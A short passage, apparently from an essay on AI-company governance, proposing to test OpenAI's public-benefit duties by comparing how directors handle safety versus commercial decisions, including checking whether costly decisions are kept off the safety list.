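A better test of the duties might compare commercial and safety decisions at OpenAI. The same PBC directors must balance competing interests when they make commercial decisions and consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. The comparison would hold the company's leaders, rivals and finances fixed. If the mission-only rule changes conduct, directors should ask for more evidence of public benefit, and accept larger losses, in decisions they treat as safety issues than in similar ones they treat as commercial. Researchers would need the dates of the SSC's delays, the reasons for them, and a list of the decisions that OpenAI classified as safety issues. They would also have to check that list, because directors who wanted to protect revenue could keep the most expensive decisions off it.
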